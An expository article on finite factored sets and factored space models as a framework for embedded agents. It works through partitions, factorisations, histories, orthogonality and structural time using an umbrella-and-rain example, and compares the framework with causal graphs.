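# Factored spaces as models of embedded agents and of the boundary between agent and environment

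## Why an agent inside the world has no given boundary

A factored space is a set of possible worlds together with a way of expressing that set as a product of independent parts, much as the plane can be expressed as a product of two lines using the coordinates x and y. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in 2021 under the name "finite factored set". Its theorems mostly concern cause, time and statistical independence, and it looks like an alternative to causal graphs. Garrabrant mainly wanted it for a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, where nobody has specified in advance which part of the world is the agent and which part is its environment.

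Most theories of rational choice assume that the boundary between agent and environment has already been drawn. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes the usual set-up as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the states of the environment as columns and the outcomes as entries. In an example from Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), an agent can carry an umbrella or leave it behind. The rows are "carry" and "leave", the columns are "rain" and "sun", and the four entries are carry-rain, carry-sun, leave-rain and leave-sun.

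Arbital's *Cartesian agent* sets out the computational version of the same picture, in which the agent and the environment are two separate Turing machines (idealised computers). Sensory information passes from the environment to the agent, and motor commands pass from the agent to the environment, across a line called the "Cartesian boundary". With this boundary in place, choosing is just calculation. A function f maps actions to rewards, and the agent takes the action a that maximises f(a).

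Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent of this kind. At each step it sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the environment's program, and acts to maximise expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats AIXI as the model example of what it calls a dualistic agent, and illustrates the idea with Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself. AIXI also fits poorly among the environments it considers, since they are all computable and it is not. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy.

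### Emmy's troubles

Alexei's counterpart, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to optimise. She has no function from actions to outcomes. Her own decision is one more fact about the environment, and she only ever takes one action, so it is rather unclear what it would mean for that action to be better than the others.

In Demski and Garrabrant's simplest example, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five. To work out the value of taking the ten, it has to condition on an event of probability zero, and the formula P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) gives 0/0.

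An agent that reasons by proof does worse. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One such statement, Q, is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If there were a proof of Q, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of Q would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic a conditional with a false premise is always true. So a proof of Q would make Q true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if Q is provable, then Q" can also prove Q. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of Q and takes the five.

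Demski and Garrabrant don't think it helps much to reply that no real machine is quite certain of its own action, because the uncertainty may come from the wrong source. If the agent would turn right only after a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, its estimate of what happens when it turns right is an estimate of what happens when it malfunctions. Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then works better, but it measures the effect of acting out of character. For example, suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may miss a theft committed on a random impulse, or excuse it as a one-off, but would reject an applicant with a settled readiness to steal.

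The other difficulties come from the same source. Because the world is bigger than Emmy, it can contain copies of her and good predictors of her. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, whether a decision by one steers both depends on where Emmy draws the line around herself, and the physics doesn't determine where that line goes. Because she is smaller than the world, she can't store even one exact hypothesis about it. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the truth is among the hypotheses, so they don't apply to her, and her beliefs may oscillate forever. Her beliefs are also part of the world they describe. Demski and Garrabrant compare her to someone mapping a road while its builders read the map and build so as to prove it wrong.

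Emmy can also change, because she consists of ordinary parts that she can improve or damage, and she can build a successor. From her perspective, building a successor that shares her goals is not deeply different from keeping her own goals stable over time.

None of this shows that a theory of embedded choice is impossible. *Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of obstacles, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that people take the ten dollars without any trouble. The survey also explains why the right answer looks so easy to an onlooker. Anyone who asks which agent would do well in the five-and-ten problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, and most of the difficulty lies in making that division.

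One can give up part of the dualistic picture and still keep this cut. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts, so they can use what they learn about themselves to predict others. Such an agent cooperates with an identical copy in the prisoner's dilemma, where classical game theory recommends defection. This is progress on copies and mutual prediction, but the data still reach the agent already sorted into actions and percepts, so the boundary stays where the modeller put it. Even in ordinary cases it isn't obvious where that should be. For example, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* raises the question of whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

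### Worlds and questions

Garrabrant starts with the worlds and introduces the agent later. A world is one complete way things could be, at the model's level of detail. The umbrella case has four worlds.

A partition divides the set of worlds into non-overlapping parts that cover it. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a 2021 talk, Garrabrant suggests reading a partition as a question about a hidden world, with the parts as the possible answers. "Does it rain?" is the partition with the parts {carry-rain, leave-rain} and {carry-sun, leave-sun}. "Does the agent get wet?" is the partition with leave-rain in one part and the remaining three worlds in the other.

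One partition is finer than another, and the other coarser, if the answer to the first always determines the answer to the second. "Which of the four worlds is it?" is finer than "Does it rain?". Neither of the questions about rain and wetness is finer than the other, because the agent can be wet or dry when it rains, and knowing that the agent is dry doesn't determine whether it rained.

The common refinement of two partitions puts two outcomes in the same part exactly when both partitions do. For rain and wetness, its parts are {leave-rain}, {carry-rain} and {carry-sun, leave-sun}. When it is sunny, knowing the part doesn't tell us whether the agent carries its umbrella.

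Four worlds allow fifteen partitions in all. "Does the agent carry its umbrella?" is one of them, with no special standing among the fifteen.

Statistical independence also requires a probability for each world. Two partitions are independent if, for every part A of the first and every part B of the second, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Suppose it rains with probability 0.3. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to carry the umbrella, carry-rain has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the two questions are independent. If the agent instead looks out of the window and carries the umbrella exactly when it rains, carry-rain has probability 0.3, but independence would require 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

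Two partitions are conditionally independent given a third if the equation for independence holds within each part of the third. Suppose the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella by looking at the morning clouds. Over a year, carrying an umbrella will be correlated with rain. Among cloudy mornings, however, knowing whether the agent carries an umbrella may give no further information about rain, and the same may be true among clear mornings.

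### The tool that factored spaces were meant to replace

A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. *Computing and Learning on Combinatorial Data* (2025) defines the standard version, a structural causal model, in which each variable's value is a function of the variables with arrows into it and of an outside cause of its own. Modellers commonly assume that the outside causes are independent of each other. In the umbrella example, arrows would run from clouds to rain, from clouds to carrying, and from both rain and carrying to getting wet, with the wind as an outside cause of getting wet. Judea Pearl, whose work made these graphs a standard tool, showed that one can often recover some of the arrows from observation alone. Given a list of variables and their joint probabilities, the pattern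 of independences can determine which way an arrow points.

D-separation is the rule for reading independences off the drawing. Z d-separates X from Y when knowing Z blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing a variable blocks a path where that variable is a link in a chain or a common cause, so knowing the clouds blocks the path from carrying through clouds to rain. Where two arrows meet head to head, as they do at getting wet, the path is blocked unless we know the value at the meeting point or of something downstream of it. If we know that the morning was cloudy and that the agent stayed dry, whether it carried an umbrella is evidence about the rain, since an agent who stayed dry without one has probably had good weather. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) states the classical theorem that Z d-separates X from Y exactly when X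 and Y are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph. For a graph to match one particular distribution, its d-separations must be exactly that distribution's independences, which is in general impossible when some variables are exact functions of others. Work on this problem continues, and *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) strengthens the separation rule for one newer kind of graph.

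### Variables as information

Garrabrant admires Pearl's method but thinks it assumes a little too much. It starts with "a collection of variables", and whoever supplied the collection has already decided how to divide up the situation. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons correctly from the wrong list. He instead takes only the set of worlds as given and counts every partition of it as a variable.

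Garrabrant's deeper reason, which he gave Filan in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, is that he sees nothing real about variables "beyond their information content". On this view, if X and X′ are perfect copies, there is no fact about whether Y depends on X or on X′. Partitions have this view built in. "Does the agent carry its umbrella?" and "Does the agent leave its umbrella at home?" have the same two parts, so they are the same partition.

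A theory of agents should handle variables at different levels of detail, because agents model each other and themselves. Suppose one variable records everything an agent does in the morning, and a coarser one records only whether it takes an umbrella. A neighbour who knows the agent's habits makes plans based on the coarser variable. In a causal graph, the modeller must decide which of the two nodes gets the arrow to the neighbour. Representing the variables as partitions avoids this choice, since the detailed variable determines the coarse one.

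Time makes the difficulty worse. An agent acts because of the consequences it expects, and those consequences come after the act, so a graph with a single node for "the consequences" contains a loop. MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), a short post by Garrabrant, proposes to remove the loop by putting a coarse version of the consequences before the decision and the detailed version after it. This is hard to represent in a causal graph because the coarse version is a function of the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to coarse, against the proposed order. One could draw a path from coarse to detailed instead, but then someone could add a second copy of the coarse node downstream of the detailed one, and the graph would not show which copy is which.

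Filan objected, it seems rightly, that an agent's model isn't strictly a function of what happens, because the agent's expectations can be wrong. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that things can be exact functions of each other relative to a high-level description even when they aren't in full physical detail, as with two calculators doing the same sum. This reply covers faithful coarse copies but not a bad weather forecast, which isn't a coarse version of the weather and needs a partition of its own. Garrabrant was unsure whether determinism was central to his disagreement with Pearl or a distraction from it.

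The approach also involves many more objects than a graph does. A graph of ten yes-or-no variables has only ten nodes, but the variables generate 1,024 worlds, which can be partitioned in far too many ways to list. In the same interview, Garrabrant admitted that he still pictured graphs when he worked through some examples.

### From 2019 to 2024

Factored space models took about five years to reach their present form, starting from the problem that *Embedded Agency* posed in 2019. Cartesian frames, introduced in 2020, keep the table of options and states but treat it as one of many ways to divide up the same worlds. Garrabrant told Filan he was dissatisfied with them because using the table still meant assuming that one could vary the agent's part and the environment's part separately. He tried to work out what that separateness consists of, which led him to finite factored sets in 2021.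 Rohin Shah, who summarised them for the *Alignment Newsletter*, described the hope as treating "agent" and "environment" as two features of the world that jointly determine it. In 2024 Garrabrant and colleagues restated the same structure in the ordinary language of random variables, as factored space models. They also proved a version of the d-separation theorem that holds for any function of the variables, such as X + Y, as well as for the variables themselves.

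## Choosing the worlds and the factors

A factorisation is a set of questions about the world in which every combination of answers is possible and each combination leaves exactly one world. In terms of partitions, it is a set B of partitions of S such that, whichever part we pick from each partition, exactly one world lies in all the parts we picked. The partitions in B are the factors, and S together with B is a factored space. Each factor must have at least two parts, because a question with only one possible answer would not help distinguish between worlds.

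The definition of a factorisation closely resembles that of a partition, and Garrabrant words the two to show this. A partition expresses S as a disjoint union of its parts, so the sizes of the parts add up to the size of S. A factorisation expresses S as a product, so the numbers of parts in the factors multiply to the size of S. For example, a set of twelve worlds could have a partition with parts of five, four and three worlds, and a factorisation whose factors have two, two and three parts.

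### Four worlds, four factorisations

The umbrella example so far has four worlds: carry-rain, carry-dry, leave-rain and leave-dry ("dry" replaces the earlier "sun" because only rain matters here). The questions "Does it rain?" and "Does the agent carry its umbrella?" form a factorisation because each of the four pairs of answers matches exactly one world.

The questions "Does it rain?" and "Does the agent get wet?" do not form a factorisation of these worlds, because no world has dry weather and a wet agent, while two have dry weather and a dry agent. The question about getting wet can't be a factor in any factorisation of these worlds. It divides them into a part with one world and a part with three, but all the parts of a factor must be the same size, since each contains one world for every combination of answers to the other factors.

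This requirement rules out ten of the fifteen partitions, and the rule that a factor needs at least two parts rules out one more. The four that remain are the finest partition, "Which of the four worlds is it?", and three that split the worlds two and two. Two of these three are the questions about rain and about carrying. The third is "Does the umbrella match the weather?", which puts carry-rain and leave-dry in one part and the other two worlds in the other. The four factorisations are:

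- "Which of the four worlds is it?" on its own
- rain and carrying
- rain and matching
- carrying and matching

The first is the trivial factorisation, which has a single factor and exists for any set of two or more worlds. Each of the others includes two of the three questions, and the answers to those two determine the answer to the third. For example, if we know whether it rains and whether the umbrella matches the weather, we know whether the agent is carrying the umbrella.

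### How much freedom the worlds leave

Six worlds have 61 factorisations and eight have 1,681. We can check the second number by hand. Eight worlds fit into a grid of two rows and four columns in 8! = 40,320 ways. Reordering the rows or the columns doesn't change the factorisation, so we divide by 2! × 4! = 48 and get 840. Eight worlds also fit into a 2 × 2 × 2 cube in 40,320 ways. We divide by 2³ = 8 for swapping the two ends of each axis and by 3! = 6 for reordering the axes, which gives 840 again. The trivial factorisation brings the total to 1,681.

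Twelve worlds have 13,638,241 factorisations, and sixteen have more than 181 billion. However, a prime number of worlds has only the trivial factorisation, since a prime is not a product of smaller numbers. *The number of factorizations of an n-element set*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), describes the counts as a multiplicative analogue of the Bell numbers, which count partitions. Garrabrant was surprised that the encyclopedia didn't already have the sequence, and added it in April 2021.

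A list of worlds does very little to determine the factors. Eight worlds can be factored in 1,681 ways, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over another. A reason to prefer "rain and carrying" to "rain and matching" has to come from knowledge of how the weather and the agent work.

The freedom to choose a factorisation also depends awkwardly on the number of worlds. If a modeller with eight worlds deletes one because it could never happen, seven are left, and only the trivial factorisation remains. It is therefore usually easier to choose the factors first. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Garrabrant points out that any finite collection of non-empty finite sets can serve as the factors. Their product is then the set of worlds, and it comes with a factorisation. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, a post presenting a bachelor's thesis, takes this approach throughout,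 as does the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues.

### Factors are sources of variation

Garrabrant told Filan that the factors don't correspond to the nodes of a causal graph and that he mostly thinks of them as "independent sources of randomness". He hesitated over this description because many of his favourite parts of the theory aren't about probability. Even without probabilities, a factor can vary while all the other factors stay fixed.

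In the same conversation he called the factors a preferred basis, which is why their set has the letter B. His example is the set of all 32 five-bit strings. One could specify a string in many ways, but the natural way is to give the first bit, the second bit and so on. "Do the first two bits match?" is then a derived question, which we answer from those two bits.

Once we add probabilities, the choice of factors becomes a substantive claim. A probability distribution on a factored space has to satisfy

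P(s) = the product, over all factors b, of P([s]_b),

where [s]_b is the part of b that contains the world s. In other words, the factors are all independent of one another. The variables in a causal graph generally aren't, since the arrows are there to show how some depend on others.

The MIRI talk uses Conway's Game of Life to illustrate the difference. The game has a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and at every step a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. A world is a complete run of the game. The rule is deterministic, so the starting board settles the whole run, and a 3 × 3 starting board allows 2⁹ = 512 runs. Garrabrant tracks only the cells whose states follow from the starting board, so the board shrinks as the run goes on. The nine factors are the questions "Was this cell alive at the start?", one for each starting cell.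 Whether the centre cell is alive one step later is also a question about the run, and a causal graph would have a node for it, but it isn't a tenth factor because the nine starting cells already determine the answer. If it were added, half of the combinations of ten answers would describe no run.

### Why the action is not a factor

The easiest mistake to make with an agent is to choose as a factor an action that depends on something the agent sees. Making two variables factors assumes that they are independent. Rain and carrying an umbrella can therefore both be factors if the agent decides by tossing a coin, but not if it looks out of the window first.

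The other factorisations of the four worlds don't help much. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. If the agent does the wrong thing on 10% of days, whatever the weather, then rain and matching are independent and can serve as factors. More realistically, the agent might forget its umbrella on 20% of rainy days and take it needlessly on 5% of dry days. The umbrella then matches the weather on 80% of rainy days and 95% of dry ones, so matching depends on rain. Carrying and matching aren't independent either, because their probabilities, 0.275 and 0.905, multiply to about 0.249, while the probability of both, which occur together only in carry-rain, is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. That leaves only the trivial factorisation.

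Four worlds are too few because they record what the agent does but not what it would have done in the other weather. Garrabrant's 2021 paper allows a model to contain more worlds than an observer can tell apart, with a function that maps each world to the outcome the observer would see.

### From a causal graph to a factored space

Garrabrant and colleagues give a general recipe for finding the extra worlds. It starts from a causal graph, in which a variable's parents are the variables with arrows running directly into it. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values its parents could take, and each of these factors has the same possible values as the variable. We can think of each factor as an answer, fixed in advance, to the question "What value will this variable take if its parents have these values?"

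A world ω fixes all of these answers at once. To find the value of a variable v in that world, we first find the values of its parents and then look up the answer for that combination:

X_v(ω) = ω_(v, X_pa(v)(ω)),

where X_v is the value of v and X_pa(v) stands for the values of its parents. A variable without parents has just one factor, which gives its value directly. Since arrows never lead back to where they started, we can work through the graph from these variables and always have the parents' values when we need them.

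In the umbrella example, a single arrow runs from the weather to the action. The weather has no parents, so it gets one factor, w, with the values rain and dry. The action has one parent with two values, so it gets two factors. The first, r, says whether the agent carries its umbrella if it rains, and the second, d, says whether it does so if the weather is dry. The action a is then a derived variable:

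a = r if w is rain, and a = d if w is dry.

Three factors with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. The probabilities below are products of the figures above, which are rain on 30% of days, r = carry with probability 0.8, and d = carry with probability 0.05.

| World | Weather w | If rain, r | If dry, d | Action a | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | carry | carry | carry | 0.012 |
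| 2 | rain | carry | leave | carry | 0.228 |
| 3 | rain | leave | carry | leave | 0.003 |
| 4 | rain | leave | leave | leave | 0.057 |
| 5 | dry | carry | carry | carry | 0.028 |
| 6 | dry | carry | leave | leave | 0.532 |
| 7 | dry | leave | carry | carry | 0.007 |
| 8 | dry | leave | leave | leave | 0.133 |

An onlooker who sees only the weather and the action can't distinguish world 1 from world 2. Their probabilities add up to 0.24, the correct probability for carry-rain, and adding the probabilities of the worlds that match each of the other three outcomes also gives the correct result. The pair (r, d) is the agent's policy, its full set of responses to what it might see. In world 6, the agent has the sensible policy of carrying the umbrella in rain and leaving it behind in dry weather, and its action is to leave it.

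Adding worlds makes it possible to avoid the mistake about the action, but doesn't guarantee it. The weather, the action and "What would the agent have done in the other weather?" also form one of the 1,681 factorisations of these eight worlds, as one can check from the table. This factorisation has the same fault as before, because it treats the action as independent of the weather.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, under this recipe, the probability distributions that fit the graph correspond one to one with those on the factored space. In the umbrella example, three probabilities determine a distribution of either kind: the chance of rain, the chance of carrying an umbrella when it rains, and the chance of carrying one when it doesn't. D-separation between nodes corresponds to orthogonality, and the order of ancestors and descendants corresponds to structural time.

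This makes the models much bigger. In the earlier graph, clouds influence both rain and carrying, and both of these influence getting wet. If every variable is yes-or-no, clouds need one factor, rain and carrying need two each, and getting wet needs four, one for each combination of rain and carrying. That makes nine factors and 512 worlds, for a situation with only 16 combinations of observable values. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents would need 1,024 factors.

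When we make r and d separate factors, we also assume that what the agent would do in rain is independent of what it would do in dry weather. No record of weather and umbrellas could confirm this, because we see only one of the two responses each day.

### More factors or fewer

Other translations use fewer factors. *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* gives each variable a single "noise" factor, which covers everything about the variable that its parents don't determine, and defines the variable as a function of its parents and this noise. In one of its examples, an effect has two yes-or-no causes and the noise is the roll of a die. The effect occurs when exactly one cause is present and the die doesn't show a six. The model has three factors and 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 worlds. The recipe in the 2024 paper would need six factors for the same graph, one for each cause and four for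 the effect, and so 64 worlds.

In the umbrella example, this approach can combine r and d into one policy factor with four values. The eight worlds stay the same, but they now factor as two by four. This assumes less, because it leaves open how the two responses are related. A distribution on this space has four free parameters, one for the weather and three for the policy, compared with three when r and d are separate. Any distribution that fits the three factors also fits the two, so merging factors never rules out a distribution that fit before. Splitting a factor can, so it needs a reason.

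In some cases r and d should not be separate factors. For example, the agent might be careful on some days and careless on others, and on careful days have the right response ready for either kind of weather. The responses then share a cause. We could merge r and d into one factor, or we could add carefulness as a factor and give the agent a response for each combination of weather and carefulness. The second option takes six factors and 64 worlds, but it shows where the connection between the responses comes from.

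Or suppose that the agent would never have the perverse policy of carrying the umbrella only in dry weather, though it might have any of the other three. We can't express this with r and d as separate factors, because the probability of the perverse policy is then the product of two probabilities. It can be zero only if the agent always carries the umbrella in rain or never carries it in dry weather. A single policy factor with three values lets us exclude just the perverse policy, and leaves six worlds.

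Using more factors has the advantage that the structure of the model makes more questions independent. If r and d are separate factors, we can vary what the agent would do in rain without changing what it would do in dry weather. Garrabrant's definition of observing the weather requires a policy that we can divide into one piece for each thing the agent might see, and a single policy factor can't be divided this way.

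The opposite extreme is the model with only one factor, "Which world is it?". Garrabrant and colleagues note that every probability distribution has a model of this kind. This generality is a weakness. With eight worlds, the single factor has seven free numbers, so the model can reproduce any pattern of weather and behaviour and excludes none. Every question with more than one possible answer depends on this factor, so no two such questions are orthogonal and none is strictly before another in structural time. If the agent does decide by tossing a coin, the model can give the right probabilities, but the independence of rain and carrying is then a coincidence in the numbers. The model also has no separate factor for the agent that could be changed while the weather stays fixed.

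## Working out histories, orthogonality and time

The history of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine which part of X the world is in. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Garrabrant explains this by imagining that one person knows the actual world and another wants to know which part of X it is in. The history is the set of factors whose values the first person would have to reveal.

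In the eight-world umbrella model, the factors are the weather, w, and the agent's responses to rain, r, and to dry weather, d. The weather is itself a factor, so its history is {w}. The history of the agent's action is {w, r, d}, because only r affects the action on a rainy day and only d affects it on a dry day. Someone who could look at the weather first would need at most two of the three values, but Garrabrant told Filan that one has to name all the factors up front.

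We can find a history by hand, checking one factor at a time. A factor belongs to h(X) exactly when the answer to X differs between some pair of worlds that differ only in that factor. In the table of eight worlds, worlds 2 and 6 differ only in the weather, and the agent carries its umbrella in world 2 but not in world 6. Worlds 1 and 3 are such a pair for r, and worlds 5 and 6 for d.

### Why there is a smallest set

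"Smallest" here means that every set of factors that settles X contains the history, which is a stronger condition than having the fewest members. It isn't obvious that any set meets this condition, because two different sets might each settle X while no set contained in both does.

In a factored space this can't happen. Suppose the sets C and D each settle X, and let s and t be any two worlds that agree on the factors C and D share. Every combination of factor values describes a world, so there is a hybrid world u that has the values of s on the factors in C and the values of t on all the others.

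- u agrees with s on all of C, so u and s are in the same part of X.
- u also agrees with t on all of D. On the factors in D but not in C, u has the values of t by construction, and on the shared factors s and t are the same. So u and t are in the same part of X.

Therefore s and t are in the same part, so the shared factors alone settle X. If we intersect all the sets that settle X, one after another, we get a set that still settles X and lies inside every other such set. Garrabrant calls the function that builds hybrids like u the "chimera function".

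The proof depends on the hybrid existing. Suppose someone wrongly treats rain, carrying and matching as three factors in the earlier model with four worlds. Rain alone settles whether it rains, and so do carrying and matching together. The intersection of these two sets is empty, and an empty set of factors doesn't settle whether it rains. Three yes-or-no factors would need eight worlds, but the model has only four, so half of the hybrids are missing.

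The proof also requires the number of factors to be finite. In the same interview, Garrabrant gave the example of an infinite string of bits with one factor for each bit. We can tell whether the string contains only finitely many ones from any tail of it, meaning all the bits after some point. But no bit belongs to every tail, so the intersection of all the tails is empty. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends histories to infinite families of factors by fixing a reference probability distribution and ignoring differences that have probability zero under it.

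For two partitions taken together, the rule is

h(X and Y) = h(X) ∪ h(Y).

The union of the two histories settles both questions. Any set that settles both questions also settles each one, so it must contain both histories. The policy is the common refinement of r and d, so its history is {r, d}. The rule also implies that a finer partition never has a smaller history than a coarser one.

### Orthogonality, and the part of the agent that is free of the weather

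Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. The policy, with history {r, d}, is orthogonal to the weather, but the action isn't, because its history includes w.

Garrabrant told Filan that if two partitions are orthogonal, one can change either without affecting the other. While developing the theory, he had used a weaker condition, which only required every answer to one question to be compatible with every answer to the other. The weather and the action meet the weaker condition, since the agent may carry or leave its umbrella in either kind of weather. But they aren't orthogonal, because changing only the weather can change what the agent does.

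For a theory of agents, this separates the agent's action from its policy, which is how it is disposed to act. The action depends partly on the environment, and an onlooker can learn something about the weather from it. The policy is the part of the agent that the weather can't alter, so the way to vary the agent while keeping the environment fixed is to vary the policy.

Orthogonality doesn't show which variable influences the other. The action and the weather share the factor w because the weather affects the agent, but the relation is symmetric and would be the same if the action affected the weather. Orthogonality also depends on the model. If people in wet climates learn to carry umbrellas, the climate affects both the weather and the policy, so the weather and the policy would no longer be orthogonal in a model with a factor for climate. Garrabrant suggests that we could also think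 of orthogonality as an assumption an agent makes to reach a decision, and that the assumption may be only approximately true.

If X and Y are orthogonal, meaning that they depend on separate sets of factors, then they are independent in every probability distribution where the factors are independent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the converse, that X and Y are orthogonal if they are independent in every such distribution.

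### Structural time

X is before Y in structural time if h(Y) contains h(X), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also has at least one more factor. In the umbrella model, the weather and r are both strictly before the action. Neither the weather nor the policy is before the other. The action and the question "Does the umbrella match the weather?" both have the history {w, r, d}, so each is before the other, but not strictly.

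The MIRI talk compares histories to the past light cones of physics. An event's past light cone contains everything that could have sent it a signal without exceeding the speed of light, including the past light cone of any earlier event that could have affected it. Similarly, in the Game of Life, a cell's state after one step depends on nine starting cells, and its state after two steps can depend on twenty-five, including those nine.

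Garrabrant and colleagues show that when a factored space comes from a causal graph, a variable's history consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. This is why structural time matches the order of ancestors and descendants in the graph. Structural time also applies to every partition of the worlds, including those with no node in the graph.

We can define the same order without histories by saying that X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X.

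- Suppose that h(Y) contains h(X). If Z has no factor in common with Y, it can't have one in common with X.
- Suppose that h(Y) doesn't contain h(X). Then some factor b is in h(X) but not in h(Y). The history of b is just {b}, so b is orthogonal to Y but not to X.

Garrabrant thinks this way of understanding time is natural even outside the theory of factored spaces. It requires only facts about which questions are separate from which, without a clock or arrows. It is less clear whether the resulting order should be called "time", and the umbrella example shows why.

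### Getting wet before leaving the umbrella

Suppose the agent gets wet exactly when it rains and the agent has no umbrella, which happens in worlds 3 and 4. Changing the weather or r can change whether the agent gets wet. Changing d can't, because d only affects what the agent does in dry weather, when it stays dry regardless. The history of "Does the agent get wet?" is therefore {w, r}. The history of the action is {w, r, d}, so getting wet is strictly before the action.

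In clock time, the agent leaves its umbrella at home before it gets wet. Structural time gives the opposite order because it compares what the two questions depend on, and the question of whether the agent gets wet depends on less. Whether the agent would carry its umbrella on a dry day affects its action but not whether it gets wet.

If we learn the values of the factors one after another, an earlier variable is always determined no later than a later one, provided that a variable only counts as determined once we know every factor in its history. Garrabrant and colleagues make this claim without the condition, which isn't quite right if taken literally. Suppose we first learn r and d, and the agent leaves its umbrella at home in both cases. We then know the action, but we still need the weather to know whether the agent gets wet.

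The order changes if we make the model a little more realistic by adding a factor for whether the umbrella leaks. The agent now gets wet if it rains and the agent has either no umbrella or a leaky one. The history of getting wet is {w, r, leak}, while that of the action is still {w, r, d}. Each has a factor that the other lacks, so neither is before the other. *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* finds the same pattern in two effects of a common cause when each effect also has its own noise.

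For getting wet to come after the action, the model must also include a case in which d matters. For example, a passing lorry might splash the agent in dry weather, and an umbrella might keep the water off. With a factor for the splash, the history of getting wet contains w, r and d as well as the new factors, so getting wet is strictly after the action. The recipe for causal graphs gives this result automatically if weather and action both have arrows into getting wet, because its factors for getting wet allow the agent to get wet on a dry day.

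A modeller who wants structural time to match clock time therefore has to include the small accidents that make later events depend on more factors than earlier ones do. Without them, a consequence can easily be earlier in structural time than the act that produces it.

Garrabrant doesn't always regard this as a defect, since *Saving Time* deliberately puts a coarse version of the consequences before the decision. The model with the leak has this kind of order. "Is the agent out in the rain without an umbrella?" has the history {w, r} and is strictly before the action, while a full description of the day has the history {w, r, d, leak} and is strictly after it. Structural time is therefore compatible with foresight, but it doesn't show that the agent has any, because nothing in the model requires the agent to consult the coarse version when it decides.

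Newcomb's problem shows the difference between the two kinds of time more clearly. Filan described a predictor called Omega that puts a lot of money in a closed box only if it predicts that he will take just that box and leave a second box containing $1,000. Garrabrant replied that if the prediction is always right, he would treat the prediction and the choice as one variable, at a single point in "logical time". In a factored space they are the same partition, so they have the same history and neither is strictly before the other, even though Omega acts before Filan chooses.

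### Independence that is only a coincidence

Orthogonal partitions are always independent, but the converse doesn't hold. The standard example has two fair coins, with one factor for each. Whether the coins land differently (the exclusive-or of the two results) is independent of how the first coin lands, but its history contains both coins, so it isn't orthogonal to the first coin.

If both coins are fair, however, the first coin and the exclusive-or are independent. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.5, the coins differ with probability 0.5, and both happen with probability 0.25. Suppose instead that the second coin lands heads 51% of the time. The chance that the coins differ is then 49% if the first lands heads and 51% if it lands tails, so the first coin carries a little information about whether they differ. The two coins remain independent of each other whatever their biases.

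It matters which coin is unfair. Garrabrant and colleagues put the 51% on the first coin, but then the chance of a difference is still 50% however the first coin lands, and the independence survives. The general formula shows this. If the first coin lands heads with probability p and the second with probability q, then

P(first heads and coins differ) − P(first heads) × P(coins differ) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q).

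If the first coin can land either way, this is zero only when q is exactly one half.

The umbrella model allows the same kind of coincidence. If the agent carries its umbrella with probability ρ in rain and δ in dry weather, then

P(rain and carry) − P(rain) × P(carry) = P(rain) × P(dry) × (ρ − δ).

With the earlier figures, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.1575. If ρ and δ happened to be equal, the action would be independent of the weather but still not orthogonal to it, and the independence would disappear if the agent became even slightly more careful in rain. The four-world model with carrying as a factor is better for an agent that tosses one coin whatever the weather.

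Garrabrant and colleagues turn this sensitivity into a general test. Two partitions are orthogonal if they stay independent under every sufficiently small change in the factors' probabilities. This works because the difference between the two sides of the independence equation is a polynomial in those probabilities, as in the two formulas above, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere.

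In their other example, someone encrypts a message by combining it with a string of random bits, again by exclusive-or. If every bit is a fair coin toss, the encrypted text gives no information about the message, so the two are independent. But the sender computed the text from the message, and anyone who also has the random bits can recover the message. This can't happen with orthogonality. If the message is orthogonal to the bits and to the text, it has no factor in common with either, so it is also orthogonal to the two together.

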